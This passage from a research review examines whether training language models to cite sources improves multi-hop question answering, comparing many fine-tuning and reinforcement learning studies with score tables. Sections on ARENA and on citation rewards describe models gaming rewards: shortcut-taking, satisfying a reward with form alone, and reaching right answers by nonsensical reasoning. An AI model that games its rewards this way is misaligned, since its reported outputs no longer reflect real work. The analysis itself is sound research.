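| Answers only | 32.3 | 47.8 | 52.1 |
| Answers and chains | 37.3 | 45.3 | 50.7 |
| Answers, chains and cited chains | 37.3 | 46.9 | 52.1 |
| All of these and quotation finding | 38.1 | 47.4 | 52.1 |
| Chains only | 30.5 | 37.3 | 50.4 |
| Cited chains only | 30.1 | 37.1 | 49.9 |

Training on answers alone raised the model's MuSiQue score from 0 to 32.3%. Adding plain reasoning chains raised it another 5 points, and then adding cited chains raised it no further, though Li and colleagues write that the citation task "notably boosts MuSiQue scores". The citation task did add 1.6 points on 2Wiki and 1.4 on HotpotQA, but these gains only offset the drops from adding plain chains, almost fully on 2Wiki and exactly on HotpotQA. Each added task also gave the model more training examples, so even these small gains may not be due to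 citations.

The last two rows come closer to a matched control. Cited chains did marginally worse than uncited ones on all three datasets, and both did worse than answers alone. Without the doubled data, cited chains were ahead by about a point on MuSiQue and 2Wiki and behind by 0.4 on HotpotQA. None of these gaps is large enough to mean much. Citations also seemed to make little difference when the finished model was prompted in different ways. On MuSiQue it scored 32.9% with bare answers, 37.9% with plain chains and 38.1% with cited chains.

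The model also learned quickly, reaching roughly 85% of its best performance with a fifth of the data, about 270 questions. That speed is much easier to explain if the model was learning what kind of answer to give than if it was acquiring a new ability to reason.

Citations may be useful for making training data even if the model trained on that data gains nothing by writing them, and these comparisons would not show that benefit. Li and colleagues used the citations and quotations to filter the teacher's output, and they took the uncited training chains from the same filtered set. If the filtering removed badly reasoned chains, the uncited version benefited too.

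### A larger test with regenerated chains

In *LongFaith*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) blame weak results from earlier datasets on errors in the reasoning chains used for training. They gave a teacher model the correct answer and the supporting passages and asked it to write a cited chain from the passages to the answer, rather than filtering out its mistakes afterwards. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on these chains for about 2,000 MuSiQue questions, with distractor passages included. For comparison, they trained another copy of Llama on uncited chains that the same teacher, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote for the same questions. The scores below are exact-match percentages on 500 questions per dataset.

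| Llama-3.1-8B | MuSiQue | 2Wiki | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned, prompted to cite | 19.0 | 39.2 | 30.4 |
| Trained on uncited chains | 40.2 | 51.8 | 52.0 |
| Trained on cited chains | 40.6 | 55.4 | 53.6 |

Cited training produced more correct answers on every dataset, with gains of 2 questions on MuSiQue, 18 on 2Wiki and 8 on HotpotQA. Only the 2Wiki gain is big enough to take seriously. On HotpotQA, 6 of the 8 extra correct answers came from the 88 comparison questions. Yang and colleagues observe that training on MuSiQue, whose answers are specific names and dates, can hurt performance on comparison questions. One model was asked whether two film directors came from the same country and answered "India" when the reference answer was "yes". Cited training may have reduced that damage, but this would be an improvement in the form of the answer.

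Training without citations produced most of the gain over the untuned model, including 21.2 of the 21.6 points on MuSiQue. When the teacher had to write cited chains without seeing the correct answer, the trained model scored 10 points lower on MuSiQue. Whether the chains were correct evidently mattered far more there than whether they included citations.

The teacher wrote the uncited chains afresh instead of deleting the markers from the cited ones, so this is not quite a matched control either. That difference could support the case for citing. The question in one printed example is when the country containing Alanje was colonised by the country that has All Saints Church, in the town known for the bombing by Gaddafi's Libya. The cited chain includes a step, with its passage number, connecting Libya to the Lockerbie bombing, and the uncited chain omits that step. One example can't establish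 that having to cite often makes a teacher more thorough, but if it does, cited chains would be better training data, and a control made by deleting their markers would miss this benefit because it would keep the extra steps.

Yang and colleagues also tried preference training, in which the model learns to favour one answer over another. Training it to favour cited chains over uncited ones gave an average of 51.0% across the three datasets, up from 49.9% with SFT on cited chains. But training it to favour cited chains written with the correct answer over cited chains written without it gave 51.5%, so the contrast between cited and uncited chains was not especially useful.

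Another set of scores makes it unclear how much the model's reasoning improved, if at all. Fine-tuning on chains from a stronger teacher, GPT-4o mini, raised Llama's token F1 on MuSiQue from 25.8% to 56.8%, but the share of responses that contained the correct answer anywhere in the text went from 64.2% to 62.8%. On 2Wiki, F1 rose by 30 points while that share fell from 86.2% to 85.6%, and on HotpotQA, F1 rose by 38 points and the share by 4. The untuned model already wrote the right answer somewhere in most of its responses, and training taught it to put that answer, briefly, after the phrase "The answer is".

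Yang and colleagues point out that the second measure is lenient. A rambling response can mention the right name but settle on a wrong one. In one of their examples, a model trained on a different dataset names Gabriel Narutowicz as Poland's first president and then answers with the Hungarian János Áder. Choosing correctly between candidates is part of reasoning, so some of the gain in F1 may reflect better reasoning. But the two measures together allow for much less improvement in reasoning than F1 alone suggests.

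In the same tests, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on the dataset that Li and colleagues had built for Vicuna, and the newer model got worse. On MuSiQue, its F1 fell from 25.8% to 13.9%, and the share of its responses containing the right answer fell from 64.2% to 19.2%. The test did not reproduce all of Li and colleagues' training tasks and data augmentation, and the fine-tuned model wrote very short responses, which lowers the second figure. Still, the cited chains that accompanied a large gain in Vicuna did not produce one in Llama, a better model.

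### Putting the evidence first

If citing helps because the model finds a passage before making a claim, the training chains should put the evidence before the claim. In *CoTAR*, Berchansky, Fleischer and colleagues (2024) tested something close to this by fine-tuning two models to write cited answers, either directly or after a chain that picked out the relevant passages, sentences or phrases. With Mistral 7B, the chain improved answer quality in all 18 combinations of dataset, citation style and type of chain, by 0.7 to 3.0 points on an average of three automatic measures. With Flan-T5 XXL, the effect ranged from a gain of 4.4 points to a loss of 4.0. The questions came from QuoteSum and MS MARCO, which are not multi-hop benchmarks. The models cited their sources in both conditions, so the gains came from the chain rather than from the citations in the answer.

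*Even Small Reasoners Should Quote Their Sources*, by Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025), has the most striking results relative to model size. They trained two models, of 350 million and about 1 billion parameters, on about 3 million synthetic examples containing literal quotations. On HotpotQA the models did about as well as the best of the 4-to-8-billion-parameter models tested, and on 2Wiki they beat all of them. MuSiQue was harder for them. Of the 864 questions that both Qwen-7B and Llama-8B got wrong, the 350-million-parameter model got 407 at least partly right.

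Langlais and colleagues compare their models with other developers' models, not with versions trained without quotations, so their results do not isolate the effect of quoting. Training on three million examples of answering from sources would probably help a small model even without quotations. The models also handled the benchmark questions in a short mode, in which the model analyses the question, answers it, and attaches the quotation to the finished statement, so the quotation has little chance to influence the answer.

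Whitecross and Rahimi do put quotations inside the reasoning. Their models can open a "recall span" at any point, and within it the software allows only words that continue an exact passage from the prompt or the model's earlier output. The models learned this from 1,795 annotated examples, followed by reinforcement learning. Removing the restriction let the model misquote. Its score on lookups after reasoning then fell from 92.8 to 72.1, which is consistent with the argument, but its score on multi-hop questions rose from 62.2 to 70.2. Exact quotation seems to help the model copy arbitrary values but hinder it when it has to combine ordinary facts. Both versions were trained to quote, so the comparison doesn't show whether quoting itself helped.

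### Removing only the index

*REFACT* (Jin, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) has the control that changes the least. A teacher model, Gemini 3.1, wrote reasoning chains in which a short verbatim quotation had to come before every claim the sources supported, which is the order the argument describes. Each quotation sat between tags that carried an index number. Jin and colleagues kept a chain only if it had the right format, reached the right answer, quoted only from the reference evidence, and quoted enough for GPT-4o to answer the question from the quotations alone. They then hid the source passages in up to 128,000 tokens of unrelated novels and journal articles and fine-tuned two Qwen3 models on the result. As a control, they trained a second copy of each model on the same chains without the index numbers.

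The table gives token F1 in per cent after SFT alone. The last column averages only the three multi-hop datasets, while Jin and colleagues' averages also include two single-document datasets.

| Model | Training | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | 2Wiki | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 62.4 | 46.2 | 67.6 | 58.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | Answers only | 62.0 | 45.8 | 67.8 | 58.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | Quotations without index | 62.1 | 43.2 | 67.4 | 57.6 |
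| Qwen3-4B | Quotations with index | 62.8 | 45.8 | 67.5 | 58.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 64.8 | 47.6 | 74.4 | 62.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Answers only | 65.5 | 47.9 | 75.3 | 62.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | Quotations without index | 63.6 | 48.4 | 73.5 | 61.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | Quotations with index | 65.2 | 48.9 | 75.2 | 63.1 |

The version with index numbers did better in all six comparisons, by 0.1 to 2.6 points. The differences are small, but their consistency makes this the best controlled evidence that some feature of the citation format helps. Jin and colleagues conclude that the model learns from the index numbers which fact supports which step.

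Their own instructions to the teacher make that explanation doubtful. The index only counts quotations, 1 for the first, 2 for the next and so on, so a model cannot learn from it where the evidence is in the prompt. The count might help the model keep track of its progress through the hops, which would be a real but modest aid to reasoning, or the difference might be due to chance. Because both versions kept the quotations, the experiment tests the effect of the labels, not the effect of grounding each step in a source.

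Compared with no training, training on indexed quotations helped little on the multi-hop datasets. The 4-billion-parameter model did no better on them than before, and its overall improvement came entirely from the single-document questions. The 8-billion-parameter model gained 0.8 points, but even that gain is uncertain because the paper gives two scores for the untuned model on MuSiQue, 47.6% in this comparison and 49.7% in its main results. With the higher score, the gain shrinks to about 0.1 points.

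Jin and colleagues also applied the LongFaith training to both Qwen3 models. F1 fell by between 2.4 and 5.6 points on HotpotQA and 2Wiki and hardly changed on MuSiQue. The Qwen3 models already reason at length before they answer, and the training cut that reasoning roughly in half. Llama-3.1-8B, which often failed to state its answer in a form the scorer could use, had gained at least 30 F1 points from the same method.

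## The case that supervised steps and rewards carry the gain

In the *LongFaith* experiments, most of the improvement came from training on reasoning chains without citations. Results like this suggest a third view, that fine-tuning can make a model better at multi-hop questions, but the improvement comes from practising worked steps or from rewards for right answers. On this view, the citations are a by-product or a way to check the work. If so, a model should improve about as much when trained without citations, and removing a reward for citing should reduce the improvement only slightly.

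### Training without citations

In *Omanic*, Gu, Tong and colleagues (2026) built 10,296 training questions and 967 test questions, each with four hops and at least one calculation. One question asks for a political party in the country of the playwright who wrote *Candida*. The party was founded as many years before 1968 as there are ways to choose a three-member committee from seven people. The playwright is Bernard Shaw, his country is Ireland, the number of committees is 35, and the party is Fine Gael. The questions are closed-book, so the models have no sources to cite. The table gives the test results in per cent.

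| Model | Four-option accuracy | Exact match | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained, answering directly | 25.65 | 9.26 | 13.77 |
| Qwen3-8B after SFT | 53.62 | 10.97 | 16.60 |
| Qwen3-8B after SFT and reinforcement learning | 53.77 | 11.79 | 17.98 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained, told to think step by step | 56.44 | 21.76 | 29.97 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, untrained, answering directly | 40.04 | 11.77 | 20.47 |
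| Llama-3.3-70B after SFT | 57.55 | 19.42 | 29.04 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, untrained, told to think step by step | 59.57 | 31.33 | 39.43 |

SFT doubled Qwen's accuracy on questions with four options, but added only 1.7 points when Qwen had to write the answer itself. Half of the training examples were multiple-choice, so the model may have learned much more about choosing between options than about working out answers.

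The starting score of 25.65% is also what guessing would produce. It may be artificially low because Gu and colleagues used Qwen3-8B as one of four models to filter their questions, discarding any that two or more of the models got right. When told to think step by step, the untrained model does much better and beats the fine-tuned model on all three measures, as does Llama.

Training therefore seems to have taught Qwen to do some of what it could already do with written steps, but without writing them out. Gu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, but they do not say whether the reference answers in their SFT data included the intermediate steps, so it is unclear whether the model learned from steps or only from final answers.

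The fine-tuned models also improved by an average of 7.41 points on six other benchmarks of reasoning and mathematics. This is better evidence of a general gain because those questions have different content. But there was no control trained on simple questions in the same format, so some of the gain could come from better answering habits.

### Does lower uncertainty mean better reasoning?

Gu and colleagues wanted to know whether SFT had taught Qwen more facts or a better way to combine them. They measured the entropy of its answers, which for four options with probabilities $p_1, \ldots, p_4$ is

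$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{4} p_i \log p_i.$$

Entropy is highest, at about 1.39, when the model spreads its probability evenly across the options, and close to zero when it puts nearly all of it on one.

Gu and colleagues then asked both models about each hop in turn, supplying the full question and the correct answers to all earlier hops. As these answers accumulated, the untrained model became less certain and the fine-tuned model more certain. When the models instead answered each hop as a separate question, the fine-tuned model was only slightly more certain than the untrained one on the first hop, but much more certain on the fourth. They argue that new factual knowledge would have helped about equally on every hop, so SFT must have taught the model to use earlier results to narrow down later ones.

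But entropy measures confidence, and a model can be confidently wrong. Putting 97% on Fine Gael and 1% on each of the other parties gives an entropy of 0.17, and so does putting 97% on Fianna Fáil. The pattern across hops also has a simpler explanation. Each full question has the same options as its fourth hop, so the model had practised choosing between fourth-hop answers thousands of times and had no such practice with the first three hops.

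### How a reward trains a model

Reinforcement learning needs no reference chain to imitate. The model writes its own answers, and training makes the better ones more likely. Most of the work on multi-hop citation uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which works as follows:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question.
2. A program, sometimes with the help of another language model, gives each answer $i$ a reward $r_i$.
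3. The program compares each reward with the rest of the group by computing an advantage, $A_i = (r_i - \mu)/\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards.
4. Training raises the probability of the tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one.
5. Two limits keep the changes small. The method ignores any benefit from moving a token's probability more than a set proportion (often 20%) in one update, and it penalises the model for drifting far from its original behaviour.

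Huang, Madala and colleagues (2025), in *RAG-RL*, add up three rewards. A correct final answer earns 5 points. Citations earn 5 points times the share of the needed passages cited, minus 2 points for each wrong citation. A further reward covers format, such as having the required tags and headings, and there is a penalty for excessive text. Suppose that a model writes four well-formatted answers to the Crush Tour question, which needs passages 8, 17 and 19:

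| Answer | Answer reward | Citation reward | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Jazz", citing 8, 17 and 19 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 1.44 |
| "Jazz", citing nothing | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0.17 |
| "Rock", citing 8 and 17 | 0 | 3.33 | 3.33 | −0.25 |
| "Jazz", citing 1, 2 and 3 | 5 | −6 | −1 | −1.35 |

The format reward is the same for all four answers, so it doesn't affect the advantages, and a model learns nothing more from it once every answer has the right format. If only the final answer counted, the three "jazz" answers would each have an advantage of 0.58, and "rock" would have −1.73. With the citation reward, training pushes harder against the right answer with bad citations than against the wrong answer with good ones. Whether that helps the model answer correctly has to be tested.

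Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so a useless citation in a high-scoring answer becomes more likely along with the rest. In this way, citations can be a by-product of training that improves something else.

### Most of RAG-RL's gain came from a format reward

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 5,000 questions per dataset. In their best version, half of the questions came with at most one distractor and half with the full set. Token F1 for answers rose from 60.7% to 68.9% on HotpotQA, from 25.9% to 47.2% on MuSiQue and from 48.7% to 70.8% on 2Wiki.

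They then trained a model on MuSiQue with the format reward alone, which does not depend on whether the answer is right. The table gives F1 scores in per cent.

| Rewards in training | Answers, needed passages only | Answers, with distractors | Citations, with distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 41.2 | 25.9 | 25.4 |
| Format only | 58.0 | 41.3 | 42.2 |
| Format, answer and citation | 65.1 | 47.2 | 64.5 |

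(The 41.3 was derived from that model's combined answer-and-citation score.) The format reward alone produced roughly 70% of the improvement in answers, with or without distractors. Much of this improvement is probably in form, since token F1 penalises long answers and the reward discouraged excess text. The other two rewards together added 6 to 7 points. A model trained with all three rewards, but only on questions with the full set of distractors, reached 40.9%, so the choice of training questions mattered about as much as those two rewards.

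Huang and colleagues did not train a model on the answer and format rewards without the citation reward, so it is unclear how much each contributed to those last points. They also gave the untrained model 32 attempts at each MuSiQue question and counted only the best one. Its answer F1 was 43.4%, not far below the trained model's 47.2% with a single attempt. Training seems mostly to have made the model more consistent at producing answers it could already produce occasionally.

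### Adding a reward for the right passages

In *Towards Transparent RAG*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2025) describe ARENA, which they later renamed TRACE. It requires the model to list the relevant passages, analyse them, and then answer. The model earns 1 point for following the format and 1 point for an exactly correct answer. Its list earns 1 point if it matches the reference list exactly, or half a point if it only overlaps. A response with full marks on all three earns a 10-point bonus. The table shows exact-match percentages for Qwen2.5-7B on 500 questions per dataset.

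| Training | HotpotQA | 2Wiki | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.4 | 33.4 | 25.2 |
| SFT on answers | 49.8 | 54.0 | 16.8 |
| SFT on reasoning and answers | 40.0 | 53.6 | 11.2 |
| GRPO with answer and format rewards | 53.4 | 62.0 | 33.2 |
| ARENA | 62.8 | 66.0 | 40.0 |

GRPO without a citation reward achieved most of the gain on 2Wiki, about half on MuSiQue and a third on HotpotQA. ARENA added 4.0 to 9.4 points, which is the strongest result in favour of a citation reward. But ARENA also changed the layout of the response, added the bonus and used a more stable version of the penalty for drifting, and any of these could have helped.

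Some of the gain carried over to a dataset the model had not trained on. A model trained only on HotpotQA and MuSiQue scored 57.8% on 2Wiki, closing three quarters of the gap between the untrained and fully trained models. It had learned more than the quirks of one dataset, though all three datasets pair Wikipedia text with short answers.

Ren and colleagues also trained a version without the bonus. Between an early checkpoint and the end of training, its exact match on HotpotQA rose from 58.4% to 60.4%, while its score for listing the right passages fell from 86.2% to 13.6%. They describe this as the model taking shortcuts, but that explanation is incomplete because the model was still losing reward for every bad list. It may have started writing lists the scorer could not read, or it may still have named the right passages in its analysis, but in either case its answers did not need a correct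 list.

### Removing the citation reward

The most useful comparison comes from *CRAFT*, in which Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from the three datasets, using several response templates. In one, the model lists passages, then reasons, then answers, and is rewarded for the list according to its F1 against the reference passages. Another drops both the list and its reward. In a third, the model gives only the answer. They trained a model on each template by SFT and by GRPO, using the same questions, and tested each model on 2,000 questions per dataset. All figures are exact-match percentages.

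| Template | Training | MuSiQue | HotpotQA | 2Wiki |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List, reasoning, answer | None | 34.35 | 54.80 | 56.05 |
| List, reasoning, answer | SFT | 29.85 | 55.70 | 59.25 |
| List, reasoning, answer | GRPO with citation reward | 55.93 | 64.70 | 77.45 |
| Reasoning, answer | None | 38.35 | 59.30 | 60.80 |
| Reasoning, answer | SFT | 31.80 | 57.90 | 63.15 |
| Reasoning, answer | GRPO | 55.82 | 65.15 | 78.09 |
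| Answer only | None | 31.55 | 53.40 | 50.60 |
| Answer only | SFT | 27.00 | 53.30 | 56.15 |
| Answer only | GRPO | 56.25 | 63.25 | 67.15 |

With GRPO, the list and its reward made almost no difference. The version with them scored 0.1 points higher on MuSiQue and about half a point lower on the other two datasets. A second pair of templates, which also asked for a plan, gave differences of −1.4, −0.6 and +0.9 points. Each score has a standard error of about one point, so these results are consistent with no effect. The versions without a list could still mention passages in their reasoning, so the comparison tests a rewarded list of sources, not all forms of citing.

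On 2Wiki, the model that wrote out its reasoning scored 11 points higher than the one that gave only answers. But on MuSiQue, the answer-only model did just as well, after rewards for the answer and the format raised its score by almost 25 points. This suggests that the gain came more from the rewards than from the written steps, at least on MuSiQue.

Format is a less likely explanation for these gains than for RAG-RL's. The untrained model already followed the list template on 98.9% of MuSiQue questions, yet GRPO raised its exact match on that dataset by more than 21 points. The model may have learned to phrase answers the way the dataset does, but a gain that large suggests it also answered more questions correctly.

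Liu and colleagues also tested a reward that targets reasoning more directly. A stronger model, Qwen3-Max, judged whether the reasoning led to the answer and whether the passages supported its claims. For templates with a plan or a list, it also checked that the reasoning followed them. Adding this reward raised exact match in all twelve combinations of template and dataset, by 1.1 to 3.0 points. It helped even for templates without a list, so checking the reasoning against the sources seems to be useful in itself. With this reward, the list template beat the plain reasoning template by 1.4, 0.8 and 0.3 points, so citing may add a small benefit.

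### Imitation and reward on the same questions

SFT did much worse than GRPO in *CRAFT*. With the full template, which includes a plan and a list, the untrained model scored 36.85% on MuSiQue. SFT lowered that to 32.35%, while GRPO with all the rewards raised it to 54.35%. Ren and colleagues also found that SFT hurt performance on MuSiQue but improved it on 2Wiki.

SFT can teach multi-hop answering, since it worked well in *LongFaith* with about a tenth as many examples. When 20,000 examples from the right datasets make a model worse, the examples or the training settings may be at fault. Software bugs can also weaken SFT baselines. In their October 2026 survey, *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, Yu, Guo and colleagues report that Limozin and colleagues (2026) traced some published advantages over plain SFT followed by reinforcement learning to bugs in the training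 software. Once they fixed the bugs, the plain sequence did best.

The advantage of rewards is clearer for citations themselves. In *Decomposition-Enhanced Training for Post-Hoc Attributions in Language Models*, Balasubramaniam, Basu and colleagues (2025) gave a model the question, the documents and the finished answer, and asked it to break the answer into parts and quote a sentence for each. Their method, DecompTune, uses SFT and then GRPO. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

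| Dataset | Training | Citation precision | Citation recall | Citation F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | SFT | 0.848 | 0.273 | 0.414 |
| MuSiQue | SFT, then GRPO | 0.885 | 0.716 | 0.792 |
| HotpotQA | SFT | 0.779 | 0.445 | 0.566 |
| HotpotQA | SFT, then GRPO | 0.834 | 0.815 | 0.825 |

After SFT the model's quotations were usually right, but on MuSiQue it found only about a quarter of the sentences it needed. GRPO corrected most of this shortfall, using a reward that gave extra weight to recall. Balasubramaniam and colleagues also found that a stronger teacher improved the results of SFT but that the advantage disappeared after GRPO. The model had the answer from the start, so these results show that a model can improve greatly at finding evidence while the answer stays fixed, but not that better citing leads to better answering.

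In *Chaining the Evidence*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) train web-search agents with C-GRPO, a method that breaks a hard question into single-hop requirements. The agent earns reward for the final answer, and also for naming each hidden entity, supporting it with a correct citation and linking the evidence into a chain that reaches the answer. Agents trained this way consistently outperformed agents trained on the final outcome alone across several search benchmarks. This is evidence for rewarding intermediate steps, but the improvement could come from naming the entities, citing them or connecting them, because the reward combines all three.

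### What supervised fine-tuning teaches

The disagreement over citations is part of a wider one about whether supervised fine-tuning teaches models to reason or to imitate the form of reasoning. Yu and colleagues find serious evidence on both sides.

As evidence of imitation, they cite a 2025 paper, unrelated to *LongFaith*, in which Yang and colleagues substantially improved a model's reasoning with ten worked examples whose content had been corrupted. A model can hardly learn correct reasoning from corrupted steps, so the examples must have prompted it to use abilities it already had. Chu and colleagues (2025) found that models' performance on unfamiliar versions of an arithmetic card game and a navigation task declined steadily during SFT. They summarized their findings as "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes".

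The best evidence on the other side comes from Yao and colleagues (2026), whose models, trained on worked steps, learned simple skills and then combined them to solve more complex problems they had not seen. Imitating the look of a solution would not be enough for that. Ren and colleagues (2026), a different group from the developers of ARENA, found that performance on unfamiliar tasks first fell during SFT and then recovered. Researchers who stop training early could therefore mistake a temporary decline for a permanent one. Yu and colleagues suggest that poor generalisation may reflect poor training conditions, such as weak base models, low-quality data or too little training, rather than a limit of SFT itself.

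Much of this research uses mathematics and similar puzzles, which differ from cited multi-hop questions in ways that matter here:

- **Where the information is:** A maths problem usually contains everything the model needs, while an open-book multi-hop question requires it to find a few facts among many passages. Corrupted examples can prompt a model to use arithmetic it already knows. They cannot tell it that the record label is in passage 17, which it has to look up each time.
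- **The length of the reasoning:** Long mathematical solutions involve false starts and corrections, and the survey reports that models trained only on the shortest correct paths do not learn to backtrack. A chain of two to four lookups needs less of this. But short cited chains can teach a model to think less, as happened when Jin and colleagues applied *LongFaith* training to Qwen3.
- **The scoring:** A numerical answer has few acceptable forms, but a name or phrase has many. Learning the expected wording can therefore raise a multi-hop score more than a maths score.

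The lookup is the main reason to doubt that findings from mathematics carry over. Training on cited chains gives a model practice at finding evidence, which training on mathematics does not, and that practice could help even if SFT teaches nothing new about how to combine facts.

### Can a model satisfy a citation reward with form alone?

A sceptic can object that a model trained with reinforcement learning might still learn to score well without using its sources. SFT trains a model to reproduce the example text, and GRPO rewards it for whatever the scoring program checks.

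Merely writing citations does little to raise a model's reward. Under the RAG-RL reward, a model that cited all 20 passages for a three-hop MuSiQue question would earn 5 points for finding every relevant passage and lose 34 for the 17 wrong ones. In the easy half of the training data, however, three-hop questions come with no distractors, so citing every passage earns full marks. In ARENA, a correct answer earns 2.5 points if it lists every passage and 13 if it lists exactly the right ones.

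A model must therefore identify the right passages to score well, but it does not have to reason from them. It could pick them out by matching names and reach its answer some other way. The passages may also lack the fact it needs. Mo, Mo and Zhu (2026), in *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering*, used a language model to judge whether the retrieved text could answer each of about 6,400 hops from MuSiQue. In 9% to 27% of hops, depending on how they counted retrieval, the system had the reference passage but the judge could not find the needed fact. The judge was somewhat stricter than human annotators, so the true share is probably lower. A reward that compares passage numbers would still give full credit for citing those passages.

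*CRAFT*'s judge is meant to catch such cases. One test question asks for the average income in the home country of a television show's creator. The untrained model identified the creator as Aaron Spelling, confused him with someone in a distractor, concluded that he was English, and then gave the correct American figure of $72,641. An answer reward would have given full credit, but the judge scored the reasoning zero.

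The judge makes mistakes too. Liu and colleagues present the trained model's response to the same question as fully faithful, which includes passing the check that its reasoning cites only listed passages. As printed, the response lists passages 8 and 4, but its reasoning also cites passage 2. Human annotators reviewed 500 responses and found 113 that failed this check, including 33 that the judge had passed.

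Small models can also learn the answer format and little else from rewards. *CRAFT*'s half-billion-parameter model went from never following the full template to following it 98% of the time, but on MuSiQue it answered only 7% of questions correctly, and under 1% of its responses were judged faithful.

The objection therefore holds for citation rewards, but it is weaker against the view that answer rewards produce the gain. The 7-billion-parameter model in *CRAFT* improved just as much on MuSiQue without a citation reward to exploit. However, answer rewards also reinforce lucky guesses and shortcuts, and the Spelling example shows how a model can earn one with reasoning that makes no sense.

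## Whether better citations come with better answers

If learning to cite made a model reason better, its answers should improve along with its citations. But both could improve for another reason, such as better instruction following, so a joint improvement is weak evidence that one causes the other. A large improvement in citations with no change in answers is more informative, because it shows a model can learn to cite much better without learning to answer better.

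### Scores before and after training

Most studies that report both citation and answer scores use the ALCE benchmark, which tests long answers rather than chains of facts. Its ASQA questions are ambiguous and have several short answers each, its ELI5 questions require explanations, and its QAMPARI questions require lists. The answer score for ASQA is exact-match recall, the share of reference short answers that appear word for word in the response.

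The table covers six training methods. FRONT comes from *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models*, and its row shows the baseline, plain SFT on cited answers. *Learning to Generate Answers with Citations via Factual Consistency Models* (Aly, Tang and colleagues, 2024) introduces CaLF, which trains a model on its own answers after an automatic checker has filtered them. *FineRef* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to draft an answer, label its citation errors and write a corrected version. C2-Cite and LongCite are SFT methods, and RAG-RL uses reinforcement learning.

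| Model | Training | Test set | Multi-hop | Citation F1 | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | Plain SFT, about 8,000 cited answers | ASQA | No | 17.6 → 65.6 | 24.3 → 40.3 |
| MistralOrca-7B | Plain SFT, 4 cited answers from ELI5 | ASQA | No | 5.7 → 71.7 | 39.5 → 38.5 |
| MistralOrca-7B | CaLF | ASQA | No | 55.6 → 81.5 | 40.2 → 41.7 |
| MistralOrca-7B | FineRef | ASQA | No | 55.6 → 84.9 | 40.2 → 43.1 |
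| Llama-3-8B | Plain SFT, synthetic cited answers | ASQA | No | 57.9 → 47.1 | 38.6 → 41.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | C2-Cite, same data | ASQA | No | 57.9 → 75.3 | 38.6 → 48.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | C2-Cite, same data | QAMPARI | No | 14.3 → 29.6 | 18.6 → 13.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LongCite, 44,600 cited answers | HotpotQA | Yes | not given → 60.3 | 69.0 → 70.8 |
| GLM-4-9B | LongCite, 44,600 cited answers | HotpotQA | Yes | not given → 64.8 | 67.5 → 71.8 |
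| Qwen2.5-7B | RAG-RL | MuSiQue | Yes | 25.4 → 64.5 | 25.9 → 47.2 |

The first score in each pair is for the untrained model, except in the LongCite rows, where it is for a model trained on the same answers without citations. (Aly and colleagues also list AGREE, a system built on Google's PaLM 2, with a citation F1 of 75.1 and an answer score of 40.9 on ASQA, but they give no scores from before its training.)

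Citation F1 rose in all but one of the rows that report both citation F1 and an answer score, usually by 15 to 66 points. Changes in answer scores ranged from a 5-point loss to a 21-point gain and did not track the changes in citation F1. The largest citation gain, 66 points, came with a one-point drop in the answer score, and the answer score rose slightly in the one row where citation F1 fell.

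### Why FRONT's baseline improved on both

Training on cited answers raised LLaMA-2-7B's citation F1 by 48 points and its answer score by 16, but ordinary chat training could account for about 14 of those 16 points. The starting model was a base model with no training in following instructions, and it saw only a few worked examples in the prompt. In the same paper, Vicuna-7B, a chat model built on LLaMA-2 with no special training in citing, scored 38.3% on answers, about 14 points above the base model. Its citation F1 was 46.4, still 19 points below the model trained on cited answers.

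LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, another chat version of the same base model, had a citation F1 of 53.7, higher than Vicuna's, but a much lower answer score of 29.9%. Evidently, the model that cites better does not always answer better, even when both started from the same weights.

The full FRONT method has two stages beyond plain SFT. In the first, the model learns to copy out supporting quotations before it answers, which should help if finding evidence improves the answer. On ASQA, this raised the 7-billion-parameter model's citation F1 from 65.6 to 67.4 but lowered its answer score from 40.3% to 39.0%. The second stage, preference training, taught the model to favor answers consistent with the quotations and raised the scores to 73.6 and 40.8%. On ELI5, the two stages together raised citation F1 from 41.2 to 56.9, but the share of reference claims that the answers covered fell from 9.6% to 9.2%.

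### Better citations with unchanged answers

The second row of the table is the clearest case of citation quality and answer quality changing separately. When MistralOrca-7B was asked to cite without any examples, its citation F1 on ASQA was 5.7. Aly and colleagues then fine-tuned it on four cited answers from ELI5, a test set with different questions and a different source of documents, and its citation F1 on ASQA rose to 71.7. Four examples can hardly teach a model to find evidence, so the model could presumably already match statements to passages fairly well and only needed to learn to write the citations down.

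When the four examples came from ASQA itself, citation F1 rose for all three models, by 5 to 44 points over prompting with examples. Answer scores fell for two models, by 3.0 and 1.8 points, and rose by 1.7 points for the third.

CaLF and FineRef improved both citation quality and correctness, but both methods also train for correctness directly. CaLF trains on a model's own answer only if the answer has good citations and covers enough of the reference facts. FineRef, by Peng and colleagues, keeps a corrected answer only if it beats the draft on both citation quality and correctness, and its reinforcement learning rewards both. Selecting for correct answers should improve answers whether or not they contain citations.

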